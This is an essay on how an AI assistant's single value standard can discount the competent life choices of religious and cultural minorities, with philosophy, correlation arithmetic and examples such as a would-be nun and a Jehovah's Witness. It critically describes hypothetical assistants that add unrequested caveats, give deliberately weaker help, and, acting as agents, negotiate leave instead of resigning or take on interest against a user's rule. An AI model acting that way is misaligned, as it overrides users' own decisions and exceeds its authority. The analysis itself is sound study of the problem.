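# How one AI assistant's value judgments can weigh against minority ways of life

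## When an assistant gives a user's choice less weight

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with decisions about work, money, health and faith. An assistant's response depends partly on its value standard, the judgments about what is good or reasonable that it uses to assess choices. If the standard does not favour a user's choice, the assistant may treat the choice as less than fully the user's to make. A human adviser can do the same, but an assistant applies one standard to millions of people, so its misjudgments can repeatedly affect the same religious, cultural or lifestyle minorities.

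Suppose a 24-year-old auditor has decided to enter an enclosed convent, where the nuns live apart from the outside world and seldom leave. She has stayed there four times over two years. She knows she will give up her income, most contact with her friends and the prospect of children. Nobody is pushing her, and her parents would rather she kept her job. She asks an assistant for a resignation letter, a plan for ending her lease and paying off her student loan, and help with her application to the prioress, but she does not ask whether she should go.

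The assistant could treat the decision as hers and do the work, or it could cooperate fully only if she can see what is at stake. That condition sounds reasonable and has a serious philosophical theory behind it.

### The Reason View

The philosopher Susan Wolf asks when we can properly praise or blame a person herself and not only what she did. She disputes the obvious answer, which she calls the Real Self View, that people are responsible when they act on values that are really their own. Her counterexample, quoted at length in Sider's lecture notes *Wolf on Freedom*, is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up at his father's side, takes on his father's values and, as an adult, sends people to prison or to torture on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes without hesitation. Wolf still doubts that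 he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with that childhood could have turned out differently.

Wolf thinks that nobody has the power to be the ultimate source of their own self, so lacking it does not set JoJo apart. As Fischer and Ravizza (1992) set out her reasoning in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, either something made a person what she is or nothing did, and a self that fully accounts for itself looks incoherent. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) instead proposes that the missing condition is sanity, which she defines unusually as the "ability cognitively and normatively to recognize and appreciate the world for what it is". JoJo has only the cognitive half of this ability, since he knows perfectly well what he is doing but cannot see that it is wrong.

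Wolf's book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) develops the idea into the Reason View, on which a free and responsible agent is one who can recognise and act on what is true and good. In Wolf's words, responsibility requires "the freedom and power to do the right thing for the right reason" (quoted in Russell, *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, 2024). This ability to grasp and respond to reasons, including moral ones, is usually called normative competence. Russell takes the term from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace and finds that Wallace and Wolf largely agree about what the competence involves.

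A person can have the ability to see and do the right thing without using it. Wolf's example is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Nothing prevents Rose from seeing or doing the right thing, so she deserves blame and JoJo does not.

Wolf admits that the view is also curiously lopsided. She had already argued in *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980) that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free even if she could not have done otherwise, whereas someone who does wrong is free only if she could have. So an observer has a pressing reason to ask what a person was able to do only after deciding that she chose badly. Few philosophers have followed Wolf. Gary Watson, whom Russell quotes, knew of only one other adherent, and Fischer and Ravizza argue that the asymmetry fails against a fuller set of examples. The experimental data in *Insanity,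 Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) also do not seem to support Wolf's claim about how people ordinarily see JoJo.

An assistant can apply a rough version of the Reason View even if no one who trained it has read Wolf. It does so when it gives full weight only to the choices of people who seem able to see what is good.

Wolf writes about praise and blame, and it takes a further step to reach the question of who should decide about an auditor's career. Knutzen (2020) takes that step in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*. He imagines a precocious seven-year-old, a stranger, who is about to do something dangerous. He asks whether she would have a stronger claim to be left alone because she has a settled outlook of her own or because she is sensitive to the reasons bearing on what she is about to do. Knutzen thinks the sensitivity would give her the stronger claim. He concludes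 that normative competence is a large part of what protects adults from paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. If he is right, someone who lacks this competence has a weaker claim against interference, although Knutzen allows that there may be other reasons to leave her alone. He acknowledges that such a view can look deeply illiberal, but argues that, properly understood, it need not be.

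### How a wrong choice turns into an incompetent one

The auditor clearly passes the factual half of Wolf's test. The other half is harder to apply, because the assistant cannot check whether she appreciates the reasons for and against convent life without some idea of what those reasons are and how much they weigh. It has to decide, for example, whether a call from God is a reason, and whether a life of prayer is a good life or a waste of her degree. The Reason View assumes that some values are better than others but does not rank them, so whoever applies it has to supply a ranking, and the assistant uses its value standard.

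The asymmetry makes this worse. Suppose the auditor has a colleague of the same age whose parents drilled ambition into her from childhood, and who now wants help to make partner by thirty. If the standard favours careers, the colleague's choice counts as right, and only the auditor faces the question of whether she could have chosen otherwise. Her Catholic school and devout grandmother then seem relevant. Sider draws the same consequence from Wolf's own cases: JoJo's upbringing, unlike an ordinary one, took away his freedom solely because it was morally incorrect.

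Wolf extends the diagnosis to people whose societies encouraged them to act badly, including the slaveowners of the 1850s and the Nazis. Unlike a nun, those people did terrible things to others. But a diagnosis of this form, that the members of a whole community cannot judge soundly, will fit any close-knit religious group whose values the observer happens to reject.

The slide from "she is choosing wrongly" to "she cannot see the reasons" then goes like this:

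1. The reasons favour staying in her career.
2. She has heard those reasons and they do not move her.
3. A person able to appreciate them would be moved.
4. So she is not able to appreciate them.

Step 1 is the verdict of the assistant's value standard. Step 3 is false even on Wolf's view, since Rose can appreciate that she ought to be grading and still watches television. The mistake is easy to make because the inference seems harmless when everyone shares the verdict. Knutzen describes a smoker who knows the risk to her health but doesn't grasp what is good for her or the reasons this gives her, and he counts her as just as "blind" as a smoker who has never heard of the risk. That seems fair, but from the outside she looks much like a weak-willed smoker, and much like one who has thought about it and prefers cigarettes to a few extra years. An observer who is certain that smoking is a mistake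 will have trouble telling which of the three she has met. If she is equally certain that joining a convent is a mistake, she will have the same trouble with the auditor.

Wolf holds a position she calls Normative Pluralism, on which Reason limits the acceptable values without always fixing one right choice, so the convent and the audit firm could both be good. Fischer and Ravizza point out that she does not require a responsible agent to be aware of every reason. She also concedes, as Russell reports, that observers cannot always know whether someone is responsible. An assistant that took all this seriously would rarely conclude that the auditor is blind. But someone still has to decide where the limits lie, and if the assistant's standard places enclosed religious life outside the acceptable range, a wide range does not help the auditor.

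### Discounting and its forms

To discount a choice is to treat it as having less authority over the person's own life because of a judgment that it is mistaken or not competently made. The slide above is one route to discounting. It is not the only one, since an assistant can think the convent a mistake and discount the choice without any view about the auditor's competence. The behaviour itself can take several forms:

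- The assistant adds caveats that she did not request. Her resignation letter arrives with a paragraph on burnout and on how hard it is to return to a profession after a gap.
- It demands more justification than it would demand of other people, for instance by asking what she is running away from before it will draft anything.
- It steers her towards alternatives, such as a sabbatical or a job with a Catholic charity.
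- It helps less well. The application to the prioress comes out flat and generic, where an application to a business school would have been sharp.
- Working as an agent, with access to her email and accounts, it acts on a goal other than hers. She tells it to resign on her behalf and it negotiates six months of unpaid leave.

These differ a lot in severity. A caveat takes her ten seconds to read. Weaker help harms her more, and she will probably not notice it, because she never sees the letter she would otherwise have received. The agent that negotiates the leave makes the decision for her.

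An assistant can give her facts without giving her choice less weight. If the convent does not admit candidates with debts, telling her so helps her carry out her choice. Knutzen argues that relevant information generally makes a choice more autonomous. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Al Mele, is Connie, who picks an investment plan while the company selling it systematically deceives her. Someone who told Connie the truth would hardly be overruling her. An assistant starts to steer a user when it selects only the facts that count against the choice, or keeps returning to them after the user has answered.

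An assistant can also disagree openly without giving a user's choice less weight. It can say that it thinks joining the convent is a mistake and then write the letter. As long as the letter is as good as it would have been anyway, the decision is still the auditor's. If anything, the disagreement treats the auditor as someone who can respond to reasons.

An assistant's refusal discounts a user's choice when it is meant to protect her from her own decision. An assistant may also decline a task because it would harm somebody else or because the assistant cannot do it well, and neither reason involves a judgment about how she should live. It may even decline to take part in something its standard counts as wrong while accepting that the decision is hers, much as a doctor with a conscientious objection does.

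The reason for an assistant's behaviour matters, but it is rarely clear from a single reply. A warning about pensions could come from a judgment about convents or from a habit of mentioning pensions to everybody. An observer has to compare many replies to tell which.

### When a discount is an error

An assistant is sometimes justified in giving a user's choice less weight. If the auditor had made up her mind yesterday after three nights without sleep, or if the prioress had told her that her family would suffer unless she joined, an assistant would have good reason to slow down. Giving a choice less weight is an error when the person made it competently, so counting these errors requires a benchmark for competence.

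Under a procedural benchmark, a choice's competence depends on how the person arrived at it: the choice must be informed, stable, uncoerced and endorsed on reflection. None of these conditions can be absolute. Nobody knows everything relevant to a decision, and Knutzen suggests a threshold of information below which a choice may not be autonomous at all and above which more information only makes it more autonomous. The auditor cannot know firsthand what thirty years of enclosure are like, but people who marry are in much the same position. An uncoerced choice must be free of deception and manipulation as well as threats, since a brainwashed person may be quite happy with the values she ends up with.

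Under a substantive benchmark, the person must also be able to recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on the choice. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes a deep rift between substantive theories and procedural ones, which he calls "formal", and sides against the procedural ones. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, likewise argues that autonomy depends on responsiveness to reasons. Two examples lend this view some support. JoJo comes close to passing the procedural test because he knows what he is doing, his values are settled, and he endorses them when he reflects. So does the deferential wife, a character invented by the philosopher Tom Hill, who forms hardly any interests of her own and is glad and proud to serve her husband. Anyone who thinks these two are not fully in charge of their lives has a reason to require more than good procedure.

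The difficulty is that a substantive benchmark cannot test a value standard, because it takes a value standard to apply one. This is easiest to see with numbers. Let $C_g$ be the number of competently made choices that members of group $g$ bring to an adviser, and let $D_g$ be the number of those choices that the adviser discounts. The group's discount rate is

$$d_g = \frac{D_g}{C_g}$$

and its excess over a comparison group $c$ is $d_g - d_c$.

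Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 women in the auditor's position ask an assistant for help with entering a convent. All 200 choices are competent by the procedural benchmark, but the assistant discounts 60 of them, a discount rate of 30%. Another 200 people, equally competent, ask for help with leaving their careers for something just as drastic but secular, such as a life at sea or a research post at a remote polar station. The assistant discounts 16 of their choices, or 8%, so the excess is 22 percentage points.

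Suppose an assessor who shares the assistant's value standard applies the substantive benchmark. He decides that 50 of the 200 women cannot appreciate the reasons for keeping their jobs, and all 50 are among the 60 whose choices the assistant discounted. Their choices no longer count as competent, so he drops them from both the numerator and the denominator. That leaves 10 discounted choices out of 150, a rate of 6.7%, slightly lower than the comparison group's. The excess has disappeared even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed. An assessor could make it disappear for any value standard, however odd, as long as he shared it.

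This is a reason to count errors with the procedural benchmark. It is no proof that procedural theories are right about autonomy, and the benchmark has a price: if some of the 200 women resemble JoJo more than Rose, the count will record some sound discounts as errors. (A defender of the assistant may also say that its standard is simply correct, but that is an objection to the moral weight of the figure and leaves the figure itself alone.)

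For questions about minorities, the excess is more informative than the rate. An assistant whose standard leads it to discount every drastic career change will have a high discount rate for everybody and an excess near zero, which is irritating for its users but does not single anyone out. A habit that the assistant applies to everyone also cannot produce an excess by itself. If it mentions pensions to all 400 people, and an observer mistakes every mention for discounting, both rates come out at 100% and the excess at zero, which hides the real difference between the groups.

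The result then depends heavily on the comparison group. That group should match the first on factors that a careful adviser would consider whatever her values, such as how much income the person gives up and how hard the decision is to reverse. If entering a convent is compared with moving to another audit firm, part of the excess will only reflect the difference in stakes. The rate also counts a stray caveat and a sabotaged resignation as one discount each, so anyone who reports it should break it down by type of discount.

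### Minorities relative to a standard

In this problem, a minority way of life is a lasting pattern of religious, cultural or personal commitments that the adviser's value standard does not favour, however many people locally share them.

In a hypothetical town, nine in ten people are devout and believe that couples should marry before they live together. A woman there asks an assistant to help her explain to her boyfriend that she will not move in before the wedding. A man asks the same assistant to help him tell his parents that he is moving in with his girlfriend next month. The assistant's standard favours living together before marriage. It gently asks the woman, who belongs to the town's majority, a series of questions about whether she is sure, but writes a warm, well-made letter for the man, who belongs to the local minority. Under the definition, she follows a minority way of life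 and he does not, although their neighbours would say the reverse.

A way of life can therefore be a minority one relative to one assistant but not another. Its followers may or may not be poor, persecuted or protected by law. The word "lasting" excludes whims and one-off gambles. An adviser may discount those too, but the gambler faces this only once, while the auditor may face it again next week when she asks how to tell her friends, and later when she asks what to do with her savings.

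### Interest and blood

Many Muslims understand their religion to forbid paying interest. Suppose a man who holds this view has been saving for six years and asks an assistant to help him plan to buy a home without an interest-bearing loan. The assistant should give him the facts, including, if true, that waiting will cost him more than a mortgage would, and then plan within his limits. It gives his choice less weight if it keeps a conventional mortgage in the plan as the sensible option, or if it offers generic saving tips instead of looking into contracts under which a bank buys the house and resells it to him in instalments at an agreed markup. An agent that manages his accounts goes further if it covers a shortfall with an interest-charging overdraft, because it then breaks his rule on his behalf.

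The judgment in this case is more likely to be that refusing interest is bad financial planning than that the man is incompetent. A value standard as ordinary as prudence with money can therefore disfavour a religion without looking moral or political.

The case also shows that the definition can be hard to apply. An assistant that puts the mortgage back into the plan is discounting the man's rule if it judged the rule to be mistaken, but not if it lost track of the rule halfway through a long answer. Here too, it helps to compare how the same assistant treats a suitable second customer, such as one who will not borrow from banks that lend to oil companies. If it drops her rule as often as his, carelessness is the better explanation.

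Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, and refusing can be fatal. Suppose a 50-year-old Witness due for surgery asks an assistant to draft a document telling his surgeons not to give him blood. In many Western jurisdictions, the law presumes that adults are capable of making their own medical decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. An assistant that states the medical risk plainly is informing him. It may also ask whether anyone in his congregation is pressuring him, because that question checks whether his choice is uncoerced without contesting the choice itself.

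The Witness is most naturally compared with other patients who refuse treatment that could prolong their lives, such as a woman who turns down a last round of chemotherapy because she wants to die at home. If the assistant questions both patients equally, the Witness has no special complaint. If it slips an exception for emergencies into his document but leaves hers as she dictated it, it has discounted his choice in the gravest way, and he may find out only after the operation. The definition covers only decisions about his own life. A Witness who refuses blood for his young daughter is deciding about her life, so an assistant that resists him has not discounted his choice in this sense.

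The adult patient's case is hard because of the idea of appreciation. The physician Edmund Howe lists, among the criteria psychiatrists commonly use to assess mental capacity, the ability to understand the alternatives and the ability to appreciate how they apply to oneself. A Witness who believes that accepting blood would cut him off from God understands that he may die, but an assessor who thinks the belief false may be inclined to say that he does not appreciate it. The legal terms will not necessarily prevent that judgment. *Constructing Competence*, a study of legal standards for medical decisions, warns that terms such as "understanding" and "rationality" may be poorly defined.

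Howe tells psychiatrists to try to keep their own moral values out of the assessment for the sake of equity. Otherwise, two identical patients could receive different verdicts because their psychiatrists hold different moral beliefs. Having one assistant assess both patients largely removes that unfairness. But if the patients are Jehovah's Witnesses and the assistant's standard is skewed against their religion, both are likely to get the wrong verdict, as are other Witnesses who ask.

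## How one shared standard turns single errors into a correlated error

The wrong verdicts on the two Jehovah's Witnesses are correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause. Here the cause is the assistant's value standard. Correlated errors need not be more frequent than the errors of separate advisers, but under some conditions a single community bears nearly all of them.

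### Three conditions for pressure on a group

An assistant's misjudgments put pressure on a way of life when three conditions hold together:

- The same error recurs across conversations. If the assistant discounts one woman's choice of a convent, it will probably discount the next woman's too.
- Features typical of one way of life trigger the error.
- No other adviser offsets it.

A recurring error weighs more on one group than on others only if its trigger is more common in that group. Suppose an assistant treats short messages as a sign of impulsiveness and makes anyone who announces a life decision in under fifteen words justify it before it will help. The same short message always gets the same response. If 20% of people in every community write such messages, including would-be nuns and would-be sailors, the assistant discounts the choices of about 200 in every 1,000 people in each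 community.

Whether a trigger is typical of a group is an empirical question, and the answer can be surprising. If members of a community mostly write in their second language and keep their messages short, the quirk about length starts to affect them as a group. As with prudence about money, the trigger needn't mention religion. An assistant that treats obedience to a superior as a warning sign will question the auditor, a Buddhist novice and perhaps a naval recruit.

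An error can also disadvantage one group even if most advisers don't make it. Suppose one careers adviser in five thinks that joining a convent wastes a degree. Women who want to become nuns then get worse treatment, on average, than women who want to go to sea, but four out of five would-be nuns still get an adviser who takes them seriously.

The remaining condition is whether the auditor has other people to turn to. She may also talk to the prioress, a former teacher and an aunt with a low opinion of accountancy. If they treat the decision as hers and help her well, the assistant's doubts will only irritate her for an evening. But other advisers can only repair the damage she notices. Nobody will rewrite her application to the prioress if she doesn't realise it is flat. And a careers counsellor who drafts his advice with the same assistant may give her its opinion as his own.

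### How widely the number of errors can vary

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 women want to enter enclosed convents and each consults one adviser. All of them have chosen competently by the procedural benchmark, so an adviser who discounts any of their choices makes an error. Each woman faces a 20% chance of this error.

In one arrangement, each person has her own adviser, drawn from a large and varied pool. Even if one in five advisers undervalues every convent he hears about, the errors are independent, because one woman getting such an adviser doesn't make the next woman more likely to get one.

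In the other arrangement, everybody consults one assistant. There is a 20% chance that its standard always discounts this way of life; otherwise it never does. Each woman's risk is the same as before, but now the error affects either all of them or none.

A formula covers both arrangements and everything in between. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the adviser discounts person $i$'s choice and 0 if not. Let $p$ be the probability of a discount, $N$ the number of people, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two people's outcomes. If $\rho$ is 0, the outcomes are independent in this setup, and if it is 1, they always match. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $\rho p(1-p)$. The share of people whose choices advisers discount is the average of the $X_i$. Its variance adds up $N$ individual variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

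$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share}) = \frac{N\,p(1-p) + N(N-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = p(1-p)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]$$

The square root of this is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically lies from its average. Multiplying it by $N$ turns the share into a number of people. For 1,000 people and $p = 0.2$, the results are:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected number of people | Standard deviation |
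|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent advisers) | 200 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 219 |
| 1 (one standard, always or never) | 200 | 400 |

The expected number of errors is 200 in both cases, but independent advisers will nearly always make between about 175 and 225, while one shared standard will produce either 0 or 1,000.

In this last case, once a company has trained its assistant, the discount rate for these women is either 0% or 100%. The 20% is the probability, before anyone knows which standard training will produce, that the rate will be 100%. After the fact, "a correlated error occurred" and "the rate for this group was 100%" describe the same event, so in a sense the correlation is an artefact of ignorance and the harm comes from a high discount rate. The correlation still matters for comparing ways of arranging advice when nobody can say in advance which groups a standard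 will misjudge.

Suppose there are fifty communities of 1,000 people each, and each community has the same 20% chance of conflicting with the shared standard. Independent advisers would discount about 200 choices in every community, while the shared standard would discount every choice in about ten communities and none in the other forty. Both would produce about 10,000 errors among 50,000 people.

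### What a correlation of 0.3 could look like

A real assistant will be less uniform than the extreme case, because its replies vary from one attempt to the next and users describe their plans differently. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a standard that discounts 64% of these women's choices, and a four-in-five chance of one that discounts 9%. The average is still 20%, and the correlation is about 0.3. Although neither standard discounts everyone or no one, the typical deviation is about 219 people, roughly seventeen times what it would be with independent advisers.

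Several assistants can produce the same figure. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people use one assistant, a fifth use a second, a tenth use a third, and the remaining 200 each ask a different person. Suppose also that each adviser, human or machine, either always or never discounts choices like theirs, independently of the other advisers. The average correlation between two people is then the chance that both use the same adviser, about $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$. (Competition authorities use the same sum of squared market shares to measure how concentrated an industry is.) If the three assistants tend to make the same mistakes, the correlation is higher.

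Only the $(1-\rho)/N$ term in the formula shrinks as more people join, because adding people averages out their separate errors but not the error they share. Among a million people with independent advisers, the standard deviation is 400 people, or 0.04 percentage points, so every large community can expect a share very close to 20%. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points, almost exactly what it was for 1,000 people. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives 4 percentage points.

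### Asking more than once

The auditor wants help with her resignation letter, telling her friends and planning her savings. She might use a chat assistant, a careers website and her bank's planning tool. If each service independently has a 20% chance of discounting her choice, the chance that all three discount it is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If all three run on one model and apply one standard that either always or never discounts choices like hers, the chance is 20%.

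| Number of services that discount the person's choice | Independent services | One shared standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 80% |
| One | 38.4% | 0% |
| Two | 9.6% | 0% |
| All three | 0.8% | 20% |

In both columns, the average is 0.6 discounts per person. More people experience no discounts under the shared standard, 80% against about 51%. But everyone else under that standard experiences systemic failure, meaning that every adviser they turn to fails them. Of the 50,000 people in the fifty communities, about 400 experience systemic failure with independent services, or eight per community. With the shared standard, about 10,000 do, and they all belong to the same ten or so communities.

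Concern about this kind of pattern began with institutions that make decisions about people, such as employers. In a monoculture, the same system or similar ones make many decisions or advise many people. The word was already used in computer security, where Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider discussed "the monoculture risk" in 2009. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan brought the idea to decision-making algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that when many decision-makers rely on exactly the same algorithm, the decision-makers themselves can end up worse off, for instance when employers compete for the same candidates. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) also alluded to the possibility that the same people would fail everywhere.

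Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced the first mathematical measure of that possibility in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their main example is a job applicant who sends a CV to many companies. If every company screens CVs with the same software and criteria, each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere. They extend the term monoculture to systems that are not identical but were built in similar ways, and they call the resulting pattern outcome homogenization.

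Their measure divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that chance alone would produce. If $f_i$ is the overall failure rate of decision-maker $i$, and there are $k$ of them, then

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ fail the same person})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

A value of 1 means people fail everywhere about as often as they would if errors were independent. For the three services with a shared standard, $H = 0.20/0.008 = 25$. If the three services err independently once the standard is fixed, the milder standard, which discounts either 64% or 9% of choices, gives a systemic failure rate of about 5.3% and a ratio of 6.6.

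The ratio has to be read alongside the failure rate. Under a fully shared standard, three services with a 5% error rate have a ratio of 400, although all three fail only the same 5% of people, compared with 20% in the example above. Bommasani and colleagues separate homogenization from accuracy so that good average performance doesn't hide the few people whom every system fails. They also grant that some people deserve to be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. Likewise, a calculation for advisers should include only competently made choices.

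Another limitation matters more for assistants. With a single decision-maker, the ratio is always 1, because failing everywhere is the same as failing once. If everybody brought one question to one assistant, monoculture would be complete, but the ratio would still be 1. The ratio is informative only when an observer counts separate consultations, or separate services built on the same model, as different decision-makers. The definition allows this, because the systems may perform different tasks and the person may give each of them different information.

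### From the same person to the same group

A homogenization ratio for individuals can be high even when no community is worse off than another. With the assistant that distrusts short messages, if the people who write tersely do so every time, the same 20% fail in all three consultations and the ratio is 25. But those people are spread evenly across communities.

To find out whether the failures gather in groups, Bommasani and colleagues replace the individual failures in the numerator with each group's failure rates. In their formula,

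$$H_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_g W(g)\, f_{g,1} \times \cdots \times f_{g,k}}{f_1 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

where $f_{g,i}$ is the failure rate of decision-maker $i$ for group $g$, and $W(g)$ is the weight that the group receives. The weights can follow the groups' sizes, be equal, or go entirely to the group with the highest rate of systemic failure. When every group has the same failure rates, as with the short messages, the ratio is 1 whichever weights one picks.

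Suppose that a tenth of users follow a way of life that the standard does not favour. Each of three services discounts 65% of their competent choices and 15% of everybody else's, which again makes 20% overall. Weighting the two groups by size gives a ratio of 3.8, weighting them equally gives 17.4, and putting all the weight on the worse-off group gives 34.3. A company that reported only the 3.8 would be telling the truth but hiding most of the problem, because nine tenths of the weight in that figure goes to people who are doing fine.

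The group version needs only group rates, which helps when privacy rules prevent anyone from following individuals between services. But it can miss the same people in a group failing repeatedly. In this example, multiplying the three rates gives $0.65^3$, so about 27% of the minority would fail everywhere. If the same 65% fail each time, the true figure is 65%, but the ratio does not change.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that unequal treatment by each service isn't enough to produce systemic failure either. For example, three services might each discount 60% of the choices from one of three equal-sized communities and none from the other two. If each service is biased against a different community, all three are unfair, but both ratios are zero because everyone has two services that don't discount their choices. If all three services are biased against the same community, the group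 ratio weighted by size is 9.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with common components produce more homogeneous outcomes, meaning that they fail the same people more often. On three algorithmic fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, generally more so for individuals than for racial groups. Building different systems on the same large model had mixed effects, which surprised them. Training only a small final layer on top of the model led to more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the whole model.

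The experiments used classifiers from 2022, which were much simpler than an assistant that writes letters and plans, so the results don't give a value of $\rho$ for the auditor's case. They are still evidence against assuming that a shared model always means a correlation near 1. A company that builds a careers adviser by writing instructions for an existing assistant changes the underlying model less than either of those methods does. Advisers built this way may therefore share more of the standard, but the experiments didn't test this.

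### What correlation changes

The average number of errors depends on $p$, not $\rho$, so nothing so far shows that an assistant makes more mistakes than the advisers it replaces, and it could well make fewer. An assistant with a 5% chance of always discounting these 1,000 women's choices would make 50 errors on average, a quarter of the previous figure, though the standard deviation is still about 218. Correlation also doesn't necessarily reduce total welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its hiring model monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". But total welfare can be high even when one community bears most of the losses.

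The first problem for a community when errors are correlated is that they are no longer spread out. With independent advisers, about 800 of the 1,000 women get proper help, as they would in every community of that size. With a shared standard, there can be a community where no one gets proper help.

Second opinions also lose value. If the first adviser has discounted the auditor's choice, the chance that the next one she asks does the same is $p + \rho(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two advisers' errors about her. With $p = 0.2$, that chance is 20% for independent advisers, 44% at a correlation of 0.3, and 100% with a fully shared standard.

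Worse, the extra opinions can mislead her. Suppose advisers question 20% of competent choices and 80% of incompetent ones, and the auditor thinks there's a 10% chance that she hasn't thought her decision through. By Bayes' rule, one adviser who questions it should raise her estimate to 31%. Three independent advisers who all question it should raise it to 88%, which would be a good reason to reconsider. Three answers from one fully shared standard should leave it at 31%, because the second and third add no information. If she doesn't realise that the careers website and the bank's planning tool run on the same model, she'll treat one opinion as three and may give up a choice she had thought through.

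People also protect themselves by choosing their advisers. When advisers differ, a woman whom one careers counsellor brushes off can go to another, and on these figures she needs 1.25 counsellors on average to find one who gives her choice full weight. She doesn't even have to search blindly. The convent will know which accountants and lawyers have been useful to earlier novices, so the chance that she meets a hostile one falls over time. Under a shared standard, such knowledge is useless unless it leads her to an adviser outside it. (How much real human advisers differ is a separate question, and they too can share a prejudice.)

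Finally, disagreement between advisers helps expose errors. If 200 women had trouble and 800 in the same position did not, they can compare notes and conclude that some of the advisers were wrong. When all 1,000 get the same sceptical questions, the questions look like what any sensible adviser would ask. The women could discover the problem only by comparing themselves with a different group, such as people leaving for a polar station, and they have little occasion to do that. An outside tester with access to the assistant can easily make that comparison, and if the tester finds an error, the developer may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

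### Scale in Anthropic's constitution for Claude

As of June 2026, *Claude's Constitution* discusses the effects of scale in several places, though never with minority ways of life as the subject. Anthropic, the company that trains Claude, published the document in January 2026 to describe the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. It uses the document in training and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

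A passage on honesty notes that Claude talks to a great many people at once. Nudging them towards its own views could therefore have an "outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer approaches that help people reason well over ones that lead to excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". This covers part of the problem. A Claude that followed it would be wary of steering the auditor towards a sabbatical. But the passage is about what people come to believe, and discounting can harm someone whose beliefs stay exactly as they were. A weak application to the prioress doesn't change the auditor's mind about God, though it may cost her the place. (Elsewhere, the constitution asks Claude not to give deliberately weaker help while implying that it is doing its best.)

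Another passage considers what Claude should do if it discovers signs of a massive fraud during a task. One reason for caution is that its errors may be duplicated across conversations and become harder to correct. So Anthropic wants Claude to keep strongly to conventional, expected behaviour, and to raise concerns or decline before taking any drastic step on its own. By the same reasoning, if the auditor has told an agent to submit her resignation, it shouldn't negotiate six months of leave instead.

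The constitution also addresses choices about one's own life. If someone decides on a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. This instruction is meant to lower $p$, the chance of a discount, whereas the remarks about scale concern the consequences of a high $\rho$. If training on it succeeds, correlation helps the auditor, because every Claude user in her position gets the same respect. But if training leaves an exception for enclosed religious life, that exception affects all of them.

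Anthropic comes closest to the calculations above when it discusses requests that somebody might misuse. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can probably tell them what not to mix. But it should refuse some very dangerous tasks even if only one person in a million would do harm.

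The same exercise could help the auditor. Among 1,000 women who ask for a resignation letter so that they can enter a convent, a few may be under pressure and most are not. An extra paragraph about burnout might make one of them reconsider, but all 1,000 would receive it, and thinking about the whole group makes that drawback visible. But Claude has to rely on its existing value standard to imagine these women. If that standard counts enclosed religious life as a mistake, Claude will picture 1,000 women who are mostly making a mistake, and will conclude that gently discouraging all of them is the best policy.

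## Evidence on whether assistants apply one value standard

The calculations about shared errors assumed that an assistant applies the same value standard across conversations. Researchers have mostly tested this with questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, sex, work and government. Comparing a model's answers with theirs shows which way it leans, but not whether it gives less weight to anyone's choice, which is harder to test.

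### Claude and the World Values Survey

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 of the survey's questions to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The questions cover six domains, from religion to economics, and Pourdavood favoured those on which national averages differ most. Pourdavood asked each question in two forms. In the survey form, the model had to choose an answer on the original scale without explanation, five times per question. In the advice form, the question became a personal dilemma. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a request for advice from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out and whose traditional family wants him condemned.

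The survey form produced at least two usable answers on 47 questions. On 40 of them, every usable answer was identical, even though Pourdavood had set the randomness of the model's replies to its maximum. The answers correlated most closely with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States had the 14th-highest correlation.

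On 31 of the 47 questions, the model's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of sex before marriage 10 out of 10, while the highest national average is 8.83. But a national average reaches 10 only if everybody answers 10, so any individual who answers 10 also falls outside the range of national averages. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate the model's extremity, and that people hesitate to pick an endpoint, while a model may simply pick one.

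The repetition matters more here than the score itself. Plenty of people would give sex before marriage a 10, but none of them advises millions of others. One condition for pressure on a group is that the same judgment recurs across conversations, and a model that gives the same answer every time meets it.

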